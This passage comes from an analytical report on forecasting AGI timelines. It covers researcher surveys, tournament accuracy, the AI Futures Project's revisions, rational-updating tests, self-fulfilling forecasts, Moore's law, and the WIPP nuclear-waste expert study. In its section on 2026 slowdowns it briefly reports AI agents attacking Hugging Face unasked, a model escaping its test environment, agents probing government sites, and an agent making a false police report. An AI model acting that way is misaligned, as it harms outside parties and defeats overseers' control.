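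### Always about twenty years away

Famous forecasts may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. They also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts', but Katja Grace later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The clustering of dates 16 to 25 years ahead doesn't depend on who was counted as an expert.

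Forecasters can keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away without being inconsistent. Someone who gives it a constant 3.4% chance each year will always put even odds on its arriving within the next twenty years. But the long wait is evidence against that estimate. If the chance had been 3.4% a year since 1950, there would have been only a 12% chance of reaching 2012 without success. By then, someone who had started in 1950 with a twenty-year forecast should have seriously considered a longer one, unless other evidence pointed the other way.

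### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some problems of collected predictions because they also reach people who would never have volunteered one. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. The 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the respondents answered. About 15% of invited researchers took part.

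The surveys asked about tasks ("high-level machine intelligence") and occupations ("full automation of labor"). The dates below are when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists them.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

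Between 2022 and 2023 the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the two changes are about the same size when expressed as probabilities. If each forecast reflects a constant yearly chance, respondents in 2022 would have given tasks a 37% chance by 2047 and occupations a 37% chance by 2116. A year later both figures were 50%. The implied yearly chance rose by a little over half in each case, from 1.8% to 2.8% for tasks and from 0.49% to 0.74% for occupations. The date for occupations moved further because, when a yearly chance is small, a modest change in it moves the median by decades.

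The 2016 and 2022 surveys show the reverse. The median date for tasks hardly moved in six years, but the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, which reflects growing confidence that AI is near.

The 2116 date for occupations also depends heavily on the curve fitted to the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so none of their answers reached as far as 2116. Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each person's three points, extended it and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Extrapolation doesn't fully explain the 48-year shift, though, because Grace and colleagues tested the shift among the respondents who named years for fixed probabilities and found it too large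 to put down to chance.

A fear of disruption to science can account for only part of the sixty-odd-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may wrongly assume that an occupation counts as automated only once employers have adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, since the survey asked only about feasibility. Just before giving a date for all jobs, the occupations group also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which probably led them to give a later date. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

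Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. For the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. One of the most distant tasks was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, for which the 50% date in the 2023 survey was about 2050.

A fourth survey took place in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025, in a comment on AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that its results should be out soon, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as coming soon that October. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered before most of the progress that has since changed other people's forecasts.

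### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters, from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They forecast threats to humanity up to 2100, along with many shorter-range developments, and tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

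Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, changed neither side's forecasts much. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when any danger of being proved wrong is far off. A more charitable explanation is that someone who believes AI will be safe until it greatly exceeds human ability has no reason to predict anything unusual in the next three years.

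By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four of these, all about AI. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

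| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to all four happening. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so they are far from independent. If they count as a single piece of evidence, it favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whose forecast for 2100 is better.

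Specialists expected too much progress in climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, which helped their accuracy in AI but hurt it in climate technology.

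The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The typical member of each group did no better than assuming no change or extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accurate short-range forecasters held particular views about risks up to 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. One reason may be that the participants were too alike in skill to tell apart, since the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Epoch AI's analysis of a later contest, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it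 later. So nobody can yet use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range view of AI to trust.

Other tournament questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. Bostrom's Oxford institute has closed since participants answered, but the question names him rather than the institute, so he can still settle it.

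### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

Few forecasters have documented their revisions as fully as the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for AGI of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

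| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The first two dates are reconstructed from Kokotajlo's probabilities for 2040, which were 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had shifted roughly 18 months earlier since January, so the April 2026 row subtracts that amount.

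In the 2025 revisions, Kokotajlo's median moved later from 2028, but by less than the headlines suggested. The revisions were widely reported as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. Several newspapers had compared the year the group thought most likely with a later median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median.

The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. The revision cited faster progress on long programming tasks and Anthropic's revenue growth, including more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue from a coding product nine months after its release. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made revenue a formal input to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, alongside the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Their dates barely changed. In effect, part of the forecast now extrapolates the income of the companies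 that pay for the research, so its accuracy depends on customers continuing to buy their products.

A larger change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers at some point in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

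These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also depend heavily on one estimate, which METR says could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues have only a preliminary idea of why their model was so wrong. Other measures looked less dramatic. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

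The recorded reasons for these revisions are mostly new test results, corrected models and, more recently, revenue. Hardly any concern a change in governments or laws. Lifland also attributes part of a 2024 revision to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon. Since August the group has forecast only what would happen if developers went as fast as technically possible, so a treaty or a ban could no longer change the headline dates.

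### What changes of mind can test

We can find some faults in a forecast for 2100 before 2100. A rational forecaster may expect to revise a probability, but the expected increases and decreases must average out to zero. Someone who says 60% today and expects to say 70% next year already has a reason to say 70%.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned a consequence of this rule into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster is rational, then on average

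total movement = starting uncertainty − remaining uncertainty

A forecaster at 50% might expect news that is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or to 20%. Movement, measured as the squared change, is 0.3² = 0.09 either way. Uncertainty, the probability of the event times the probability that it doesn't happen, falls by the same amount, from 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Uncertainty is zero once the question resolves, so the expected movement over a forecast's life equals its starting uncertainty. For a forecast of 80%, such as LEAP's for AGI by 2100, that is 0.16, or sixteen changes of 10 percentage points. A panel that moved by 10 points every year would probably be overreacting to the news, and people could notice this in the 2040s.

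A single forecast history proves little, because the rule is about averages. A rational forecaster could go from 50% to 20% and back to 50% as often as one time in four, even though that is a movement of 0.18 with no net reduction in uncertainty. People therefore need many forecasts to tell overreaction from bad luck. A forecaster who stubbornly says 80% every year also satisfies the rule until the question resolves, since there is neither movement nor any reduction in uncertainty.

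A related limit applies to large changes in one direction. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, because otherwise the average of their later forecasts would exceed 10%. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036. By January 2026 his median for AGI was January 2035, which implies more than 50% by 2036. The two definitions differ somewhat. If they are close enough to compare, his 2021 forecast implied at most about a one-in-five chance of such a change, which makes it surprising but not evidence of irrationality.

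The researchers' surveys look unremarkable by this test. On the constant-chance reading, the probability of machines doing every task by 2047 rose from 37% to 50% in 14 months. That is about 8% of the expected lifetime movement, compared with about 5% at an even pace. The respondents were not all the same each time, so some of the change may come from who answered.

The median date in a sound forecast can drift predictably. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year would put the median at 2046 in 2026, and would expect to move it to 2047 a year later if AGI hasn't arrived. Their probability of AGI by 2046 should stay the same on average. It falls from 50% to 48% if the year passes without AGI and rises to 100% if AGI arrives, and these outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, average 50%. Critics are therefore wrong to treat every postponed median as a failed prediction.

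The revisions since 2022 don't follow a steady trend. Most moved to earlier dates in 2022 and 2023, some moved later in 2025, and the AI Futures Project's moved earlier again in 2026. Forecasts of specific abilities provide better evidence of a shared bias. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose participants were about right on test scores for 2025. They did worse on business and society, underestimating the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI.

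### A moving date and a fixed "eventually"

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved back and forth, but the AI Futures Project's belief that people will eventually build AGI did not change. These are consistent, because a median can move without changing the chance that AGI ever arrives. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 2% chance that it arrives each year. Their median is 40 years away. If new evidence persuades them that the yearly chance is 4%, the median drops to 20 years, but the chance that AGI ever arrives stays at 90%.

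Conversely, a forecaster's estimate of the chance that AGI ever arrives can fall without moving the median year. This forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the median year, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. If they come to expect later governments to end AI research for good in half of the cases where it would have succeeded after the median year, their estimate of the chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 90% to 70%, but their median year stays the same. A survey that asked only for the median year would not detect this change.

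## Do forecasts change the institutions they describe?

The AI Futures Project revises the dates in its forecasts when AI companies build better systems or earn more money. Such forecasts can also affect AI development, since executives, investors and legislators read them and may act on them. This effect of a published forecast on the thing it forecasts is called reflexivity, and it doesn't arise in astronomy, where predicting an eclipse has no effect on the moon's orbit.

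Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes the best-known way a forecast can change an institution. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, they all try to withdraw their money at once, and the bank fails. The sociologist also wrote about prophecies that defeat themselves. In a 1936 paper, he argued that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers was one of these. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised to bargain with their employers, and the unions slowed or stopped the decline that Marx had foreseen. This is a closer parallel to a forecast about 2100 than a bank run is, because it took decades rather than days and depended on people building up an institution.

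### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two papers published in 1954 proved that a public forecast can often be accurate even when the thing it describes reacts to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered price forecasts, and Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can win extra votes for the leader or for the underdog.

A forecaster publishes a probability *f* that an event will happen, and the event's true chance once everyone has reacted to the forecast is *r*(*f*). The forecast is right if *r*(*f*) = *f*. The true chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must be right.

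In the first of these invented cases, a confident forecast attracts funding. In the second, it alarms governments into restricting research.

| Published forecast | True chance if forecasts encourage: 0.3 + 0.5*f* | True chance if forecasts alarm: 0.8 − 0.6*f* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% | **50%** |
| 60% | **60%** | 44% |
| 80% | 70% | 32% |

In the first case, the only correct forecast is 60%, because *f* = 0.3 + 0.5*f* gives *f* = 0.6. In the second, it is 50%, because *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f* gives *f* = 0.5. A forecaster in the second case who expected to be ignored would publish 80% and be wrong by 48 points, because publishing that forecast would lower the probability to 32%.

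Grunberg and Modigliani's proof shows that a correct figure exists, but not how to find it. They assumed that the forecaster knows how the public will react. For a forecast about 2100, that means knowing how governments that don't exist yet will respond to expert opinion, which sceptics doubt anyone can know.

### When no figure is right, or several are

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't respond continuously to a poll. A probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but it can still change abruptly if a forecast triggers a political decision. Suppose governments will ban AGI research if a respected panel puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50% or more, and that the chance is 70% without a ban and 20% with one. The panel then can't publish a correct forecast, because any figure below 50% would be too low and any figure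 of 50% or more would be too high.

More than one forecast can also be correct. For example, investors might give up if the forecast is below 30%, leaving a 10% chance of AGI, and commit fully if it is above 70%, raising the chance to 80%. If the chance rises in a straight line between those points, forecasts of 10%, 57% and 80% would all be correct. The panel could not use evidence about the technology to choose among them, and publishing one would help determine what happened.

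A single panel rarely has that much influence. If a twenty-point move in LEAP's median shifts the true chance by only one point, the panelists can ignore their own effect. The problem is more serious for expert opinion as a whole, because governments and investors are more likely to respond to a widely shared view.

### Predictions by machine

Companies face the same problem when they use software to predict people's behaviour. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and two colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the software on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this eventually stabilises the predictions if they affect people's behaviour weakly enough.

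For a single probability with a Brier score, "weakly enough" means the true chance always moves by less than the forecast does. In the first case above, the true chance moves half as far, so a panel that began at 80% and kept correcting itself would publish 70%, 65%, 62.5% and so on towards 60%.

A stronger response can prevent this. Suppose the forecast that would trigger a ban is unknown, but equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The response is then continuous, and a forecast of about 49% is correct. But a panel that started at 50% would move to 45%, then 57.5%, 26%, 70% and 20%, and would then alternate between 70% and 20% forever. A real panel could not follow this procedure, because AGI arrives at most once, whereas a bank sees thousands of loans succeed or fail before it retrains its software.

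Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a prediction that is correct given its own effects from one that gets the best score. The difference matters to anyone who pays forecasters by results. In the first case, the correct forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, the true chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, because the event has become more predictable. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome.

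### The Lucas critique

People also respond to policies, so a forecast can fail even if nobody reads it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect different rules. American data from the 1960s showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But workers and companies came to expect inflation and allowed for it when setting wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment disappeared. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%, both well above their 1969 levels, although higher oil prices also contributed.

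Forecasters who extend AI trends across a change of regime face the same risk. Suppose a government announced in 2027 that it would ban the training of larger models from 2030. Companies would then have a reason to rush their largest training runs before the deadline, or to build abroad, so a forecast that continued the current trend until 2030 and then stopped it could be wrong both before and after 2030.

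Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. In AI, the relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance is probably one of these things, since no law can alter it directly, but policy can change how much computing power companies buy. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as more robust signals than the relationship between computing power and performance. They base this rating on how consistent and independent the signals are, and they may be right while policy stays the same. For a forecast that has to hold when policy changes, the order should probably be reversed.

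### Moore's law

The best-documented case of a technology forecast influencing its own outcome comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

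Chipmakers turned Moore's observation into a plan. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their research. A shared date was useful because a new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, and a supplier who is ready two years early or late loses money. In 1996 Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognised that a company that didn't keep up with it would fall behind.

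The roadmaps' record partly supports him. The 1994 edition expected chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001, but manufacturers were making them by 1999, partly because companies treated the forecast dates as targets to beat.

The same companies followed the same roadmap for clock speed but missed the target. The 2001 edition expected processors to run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but those in personal computers ran at less than 4 that year because faster chips overheated. Companies could use a roadmap to coordinate feasible work, but agreeing on a date did not solve the overheating.

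By the 2010s only a handful of companies could afford the most advanced factories, and they preferred their own plans. The organisation behind the roadmap, by then international, published its last edition in 2016, and the engineers' association IEEE began a broader one. Nvidia's leading chip for AI had about 15 billion transistors in 2016, and its successor in 2022 had 80 billion on a somewhat larger piece of silicon. The count doubled about every two and a half years, slower than the two years of Moore's law. The end of the roadmap can't explain much of this slowdown, since one reason the industry gave it up was that shrinking transistors had already become harder. But the continued progress doesn't prove that the roadmap never mattered, because the remaining chipmakers and their suppliers still had their own plans and schedules.

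### Does expecting AGI bring it closer?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Forecasts may also encourage rivalry. Fisher and Severini cite Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that superintelligent machines would be so advantageous that people would stop at nothing to build them first. They conclude that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to move early. If each company builds because it expects the others to build, the expectation sustains itself, as in the run on Merton's bank.

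Warnings can have the same effect, because a reader who trusts rivals less than himself can take a forecast of danger as a reason to hurry. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long written about the risks of AI, but also argues that refusing to build it would leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

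There is some historical evidence that expectations influence funding. When Britain and the United States started large computing programmes in 1983, officials in both countries pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which they feared would succeed. That expectation helped to release hundreds of millions of dollars, but it turned out to be wrong. Neither the Japanese project nor the Western programmes produced the predicted machine that could reason like a person.

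### Do warnings slow it down?

The strongest case for restraint comes from 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development that day, within nine hours of one another. Amodei did so first, in an essay, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed with him.

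*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) contains a short-horizon forecast. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

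OpenAI's own pauses also followed incidents. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped training its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes a second pause within three months, again after agents behaved unexpectedly.

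Musk and Altman had been warning of catastrophe since 2014 and 2015, but companies did not slow down until an actual attack, and then did so within weeks. This suggests that long-range warnings alone were not enough. They may still have contributed, because people who had heard them for a decade were more likely to see the attack as an omen than as an ordinary software fault. Politics is another explanation. Berkowitz points to unpopular data centres, an election 51 days away and legislators who wanted to act, and thinks volunteering to slow down may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

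Restraint also provoked reactions. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Others argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The suit alleges that customers would get less for their paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A forecaster who expects warnings to bring restraint therefore has to consider how competitors, customers and courts will respond to it.

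### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

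Much of the plaintiffs' case consists of the defendants' own forecasts. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 post, Musk's remark that AI could bring "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on the possibility of AGI by 2030. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs combine these forecasts with past incidents, including the July attack and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

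In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending two months later, according to Claims Journal. Eight states have also sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. It is too early to say whether the plaintiffs will win. If they do, warnings about AI will have helped to prevent what they warned about, as Marx's did in Merton's account.

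The suit also raises the question of what a figure like 25% means. Amodei says the risk depends on what developers and societies do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose he thought the risk was 40% without serious restraint and 10% with it, and gave restraint a 50% chance. His overall figure would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. A judge who wanted to know the danger of letting the companies carry on as before would need the 40%, and would underestimate the danger by using the 25%. The 25% would be the right figure only if it already assumed that the companies would carry on as before.

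Companies whose warnings are quoted in court may publish fewer of them, which would leave outside forecasters with less information. This is a guess, but other laws require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's November share registration, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

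### How large are the effects?

Nobody has measured how much a published forecast of AGI changes the chance of AGI. Sarma and colleagues offer no estimate for AI, and their only worked case is Moore's law. Investment in AI has grown as forecasts have moved earlier, but better models would likely cause both, so the correlation doesn't show how much the forecasts contributed. It is similarly hard to tell whether forecasts influenced the events of 2026. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators since his first essay, and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the incidents that alarmed him also alarmed the government, so those incidents, rather than his essay, may explain the steps.

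Experiments in other fields can separate the two. In 2008 the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts published a study of an online music market with more than 12,000 participants. They showed some participants the songs' true download counts and others a reversed ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared most popular. The false ranking made many of the songs it promoted more popular, but some of the best songs gradually recovered, so quality limited the effect. Researchers could run a modest version for AI by showing officials or investors different forecasts at random and asking what they would fund. This would measure their intentions, but not whether the forecasts made AGI come sooner.

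Some forecasters now openly want to influence the outcome. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Advocates may be tempted to publish whatever dates help their cause, which could be early or late depending on whether early dates produce more alarm or more investment. Lifland's group now forecasts only what would happen without a slowdown, so a pause would prevent its dates from being tested but would not make them wrong.

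Like other institutional changes, those caused by forecasts matter for a date as distant as 2100 mostly if they last. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "even an extra year or two". If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a two-year delay lowers the chance that it arrives by 2100 only from 78% to 77%. To change that figure much, a forecast would have to help cause something that outlives its readers, such as a treaty that later governments keep or a race that they can't stop.

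## How have other fields put numbers on futures with unknown institutions?

Like AI forecasters, nuclear regulators, climate scientists and growth economists have needed numbers for periods that present governments may not survive. Some of them concluded that no one could produce the numbers they were asked for.

### Sixteen experts and 10,000 years

The US government buries long-lived radioactive waste from its weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, 655 metres down in a bed of salt. A 1985 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered the site's first 10,000 years. Calculations showed that nothing would escape for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed the waste. The main danger was that people who did not know the waste was there would drill into it.

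*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how sixteen experts from the physical, social and political sciences estimated the risk of such intrusion. Working in four teams of four, they toured the site, had some training in probability, and went away for two months to imagine future societies. When they returned, interviewers asked two of the teams for an overall guess first and then for the separate judgements needed to calculate it, so that any mismatch would show up.

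The Southwest team began with politics. It gave the United States a 0.1% chance of controlling the site for the whole 10,000 years, and one of its imagined futures had a "Free State of Chihuahua" in charge. It then considered three paths for technology. These are the team's average figures if political control changes:

| Path of technology | Chance of path | Chance of intrusion on that path | Product |
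|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 47.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Steady decline | 8.75% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Repeated loss and recovery | 43.75% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **8.0%** |

Loss and recovery is the most dangerous path because people could forget the waste and later relearn how to drill. The total is calculated in the same way as a sum over regimes, and the change of government has little effect on it. With the team's figures for permanent American control, the total would still be about 5%. Individual members' estimates differed by more than that, with medians from 3% to 22%.

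The Washington A team considered four futures that differed in demand for the earth's resources: continued growth, a radical increase, a collapse through war or political upheaval, and a steady state with extensive recycling. The averaged judgements gave a 23% chance of intrusion in the first 200 years and 17% in the remaining 9,800.

The estimates of one member of that team show how much a single institutional assumption can matter. He first guessed a 7% chance of intrusion because he expected guards and other active controls to last. He gave them a 90% chance of still working after 200 years if growth continued. His colleagues expected that chance to halve every 25 years, which leaves less than 1% after 200. When he made the detailed judgements assuming no active controls, his answers implied a 70% chance of intrusion.

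The most comparable estimate across all four teams is the chance that people looking for resources would drill or dig into the waste during the 10,000 years.

| Team | What divided its futures | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Technology, population, value of materials, knowledge of the site | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Political control, path of technology | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Demand for resources | 20% |
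| Washington B | Wealth and technology, government control, climate, resource prices | 1.0% |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, partly because the teams used different definitions. Boston and Washington B counted only drilling for oil and gas, so Hora and colleagues declined to average the teams' figures. The teams also disagreed about institutions, which explains another part of the gap. Washington B gave the government an 80% chance of keeping prudent and effective control of the site for 200 years. Washington A's figures for active controls, averaged over the same period, ranged from 13% to 39% depending on which future it considered.

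When a forecast sets out its steps, readers can check the arithmetic even if nobody will live to see whether the forecast was right. Washington B's judgements implied a 34% chance of gas drilling in the area and a 20% chance that government control would fail to prevent it, so the chance of a well there was 0.34 × 0.20 = 6.8%, though such a well could still miss the waste. A few lines later the report mistakenly uses 27%, which is 0.34 × 0.80, the chance of drilling multiplied by the chance that control succeeds.

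The teams also worried that their warnings could backfire. Two of the four recommended considering no markers at all, because a monument might attract curious people.

According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, the Department of Energy chose to predict WIPP's intrusion rate from subjective judgements like these. In 1996 the EPA replaced most of that judgement with rules. It told the operators to assume that the future would resemble the present in everything except geology, groundwater and climate, and to base the rate of deep drilling on the previous hundred years in the surrounding basin. WIPP opened in 1999. Its operators have to apply for recertification every five years, so changes such as the local shale boom eventually enter the calculation.

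### One borehole instead of a probability

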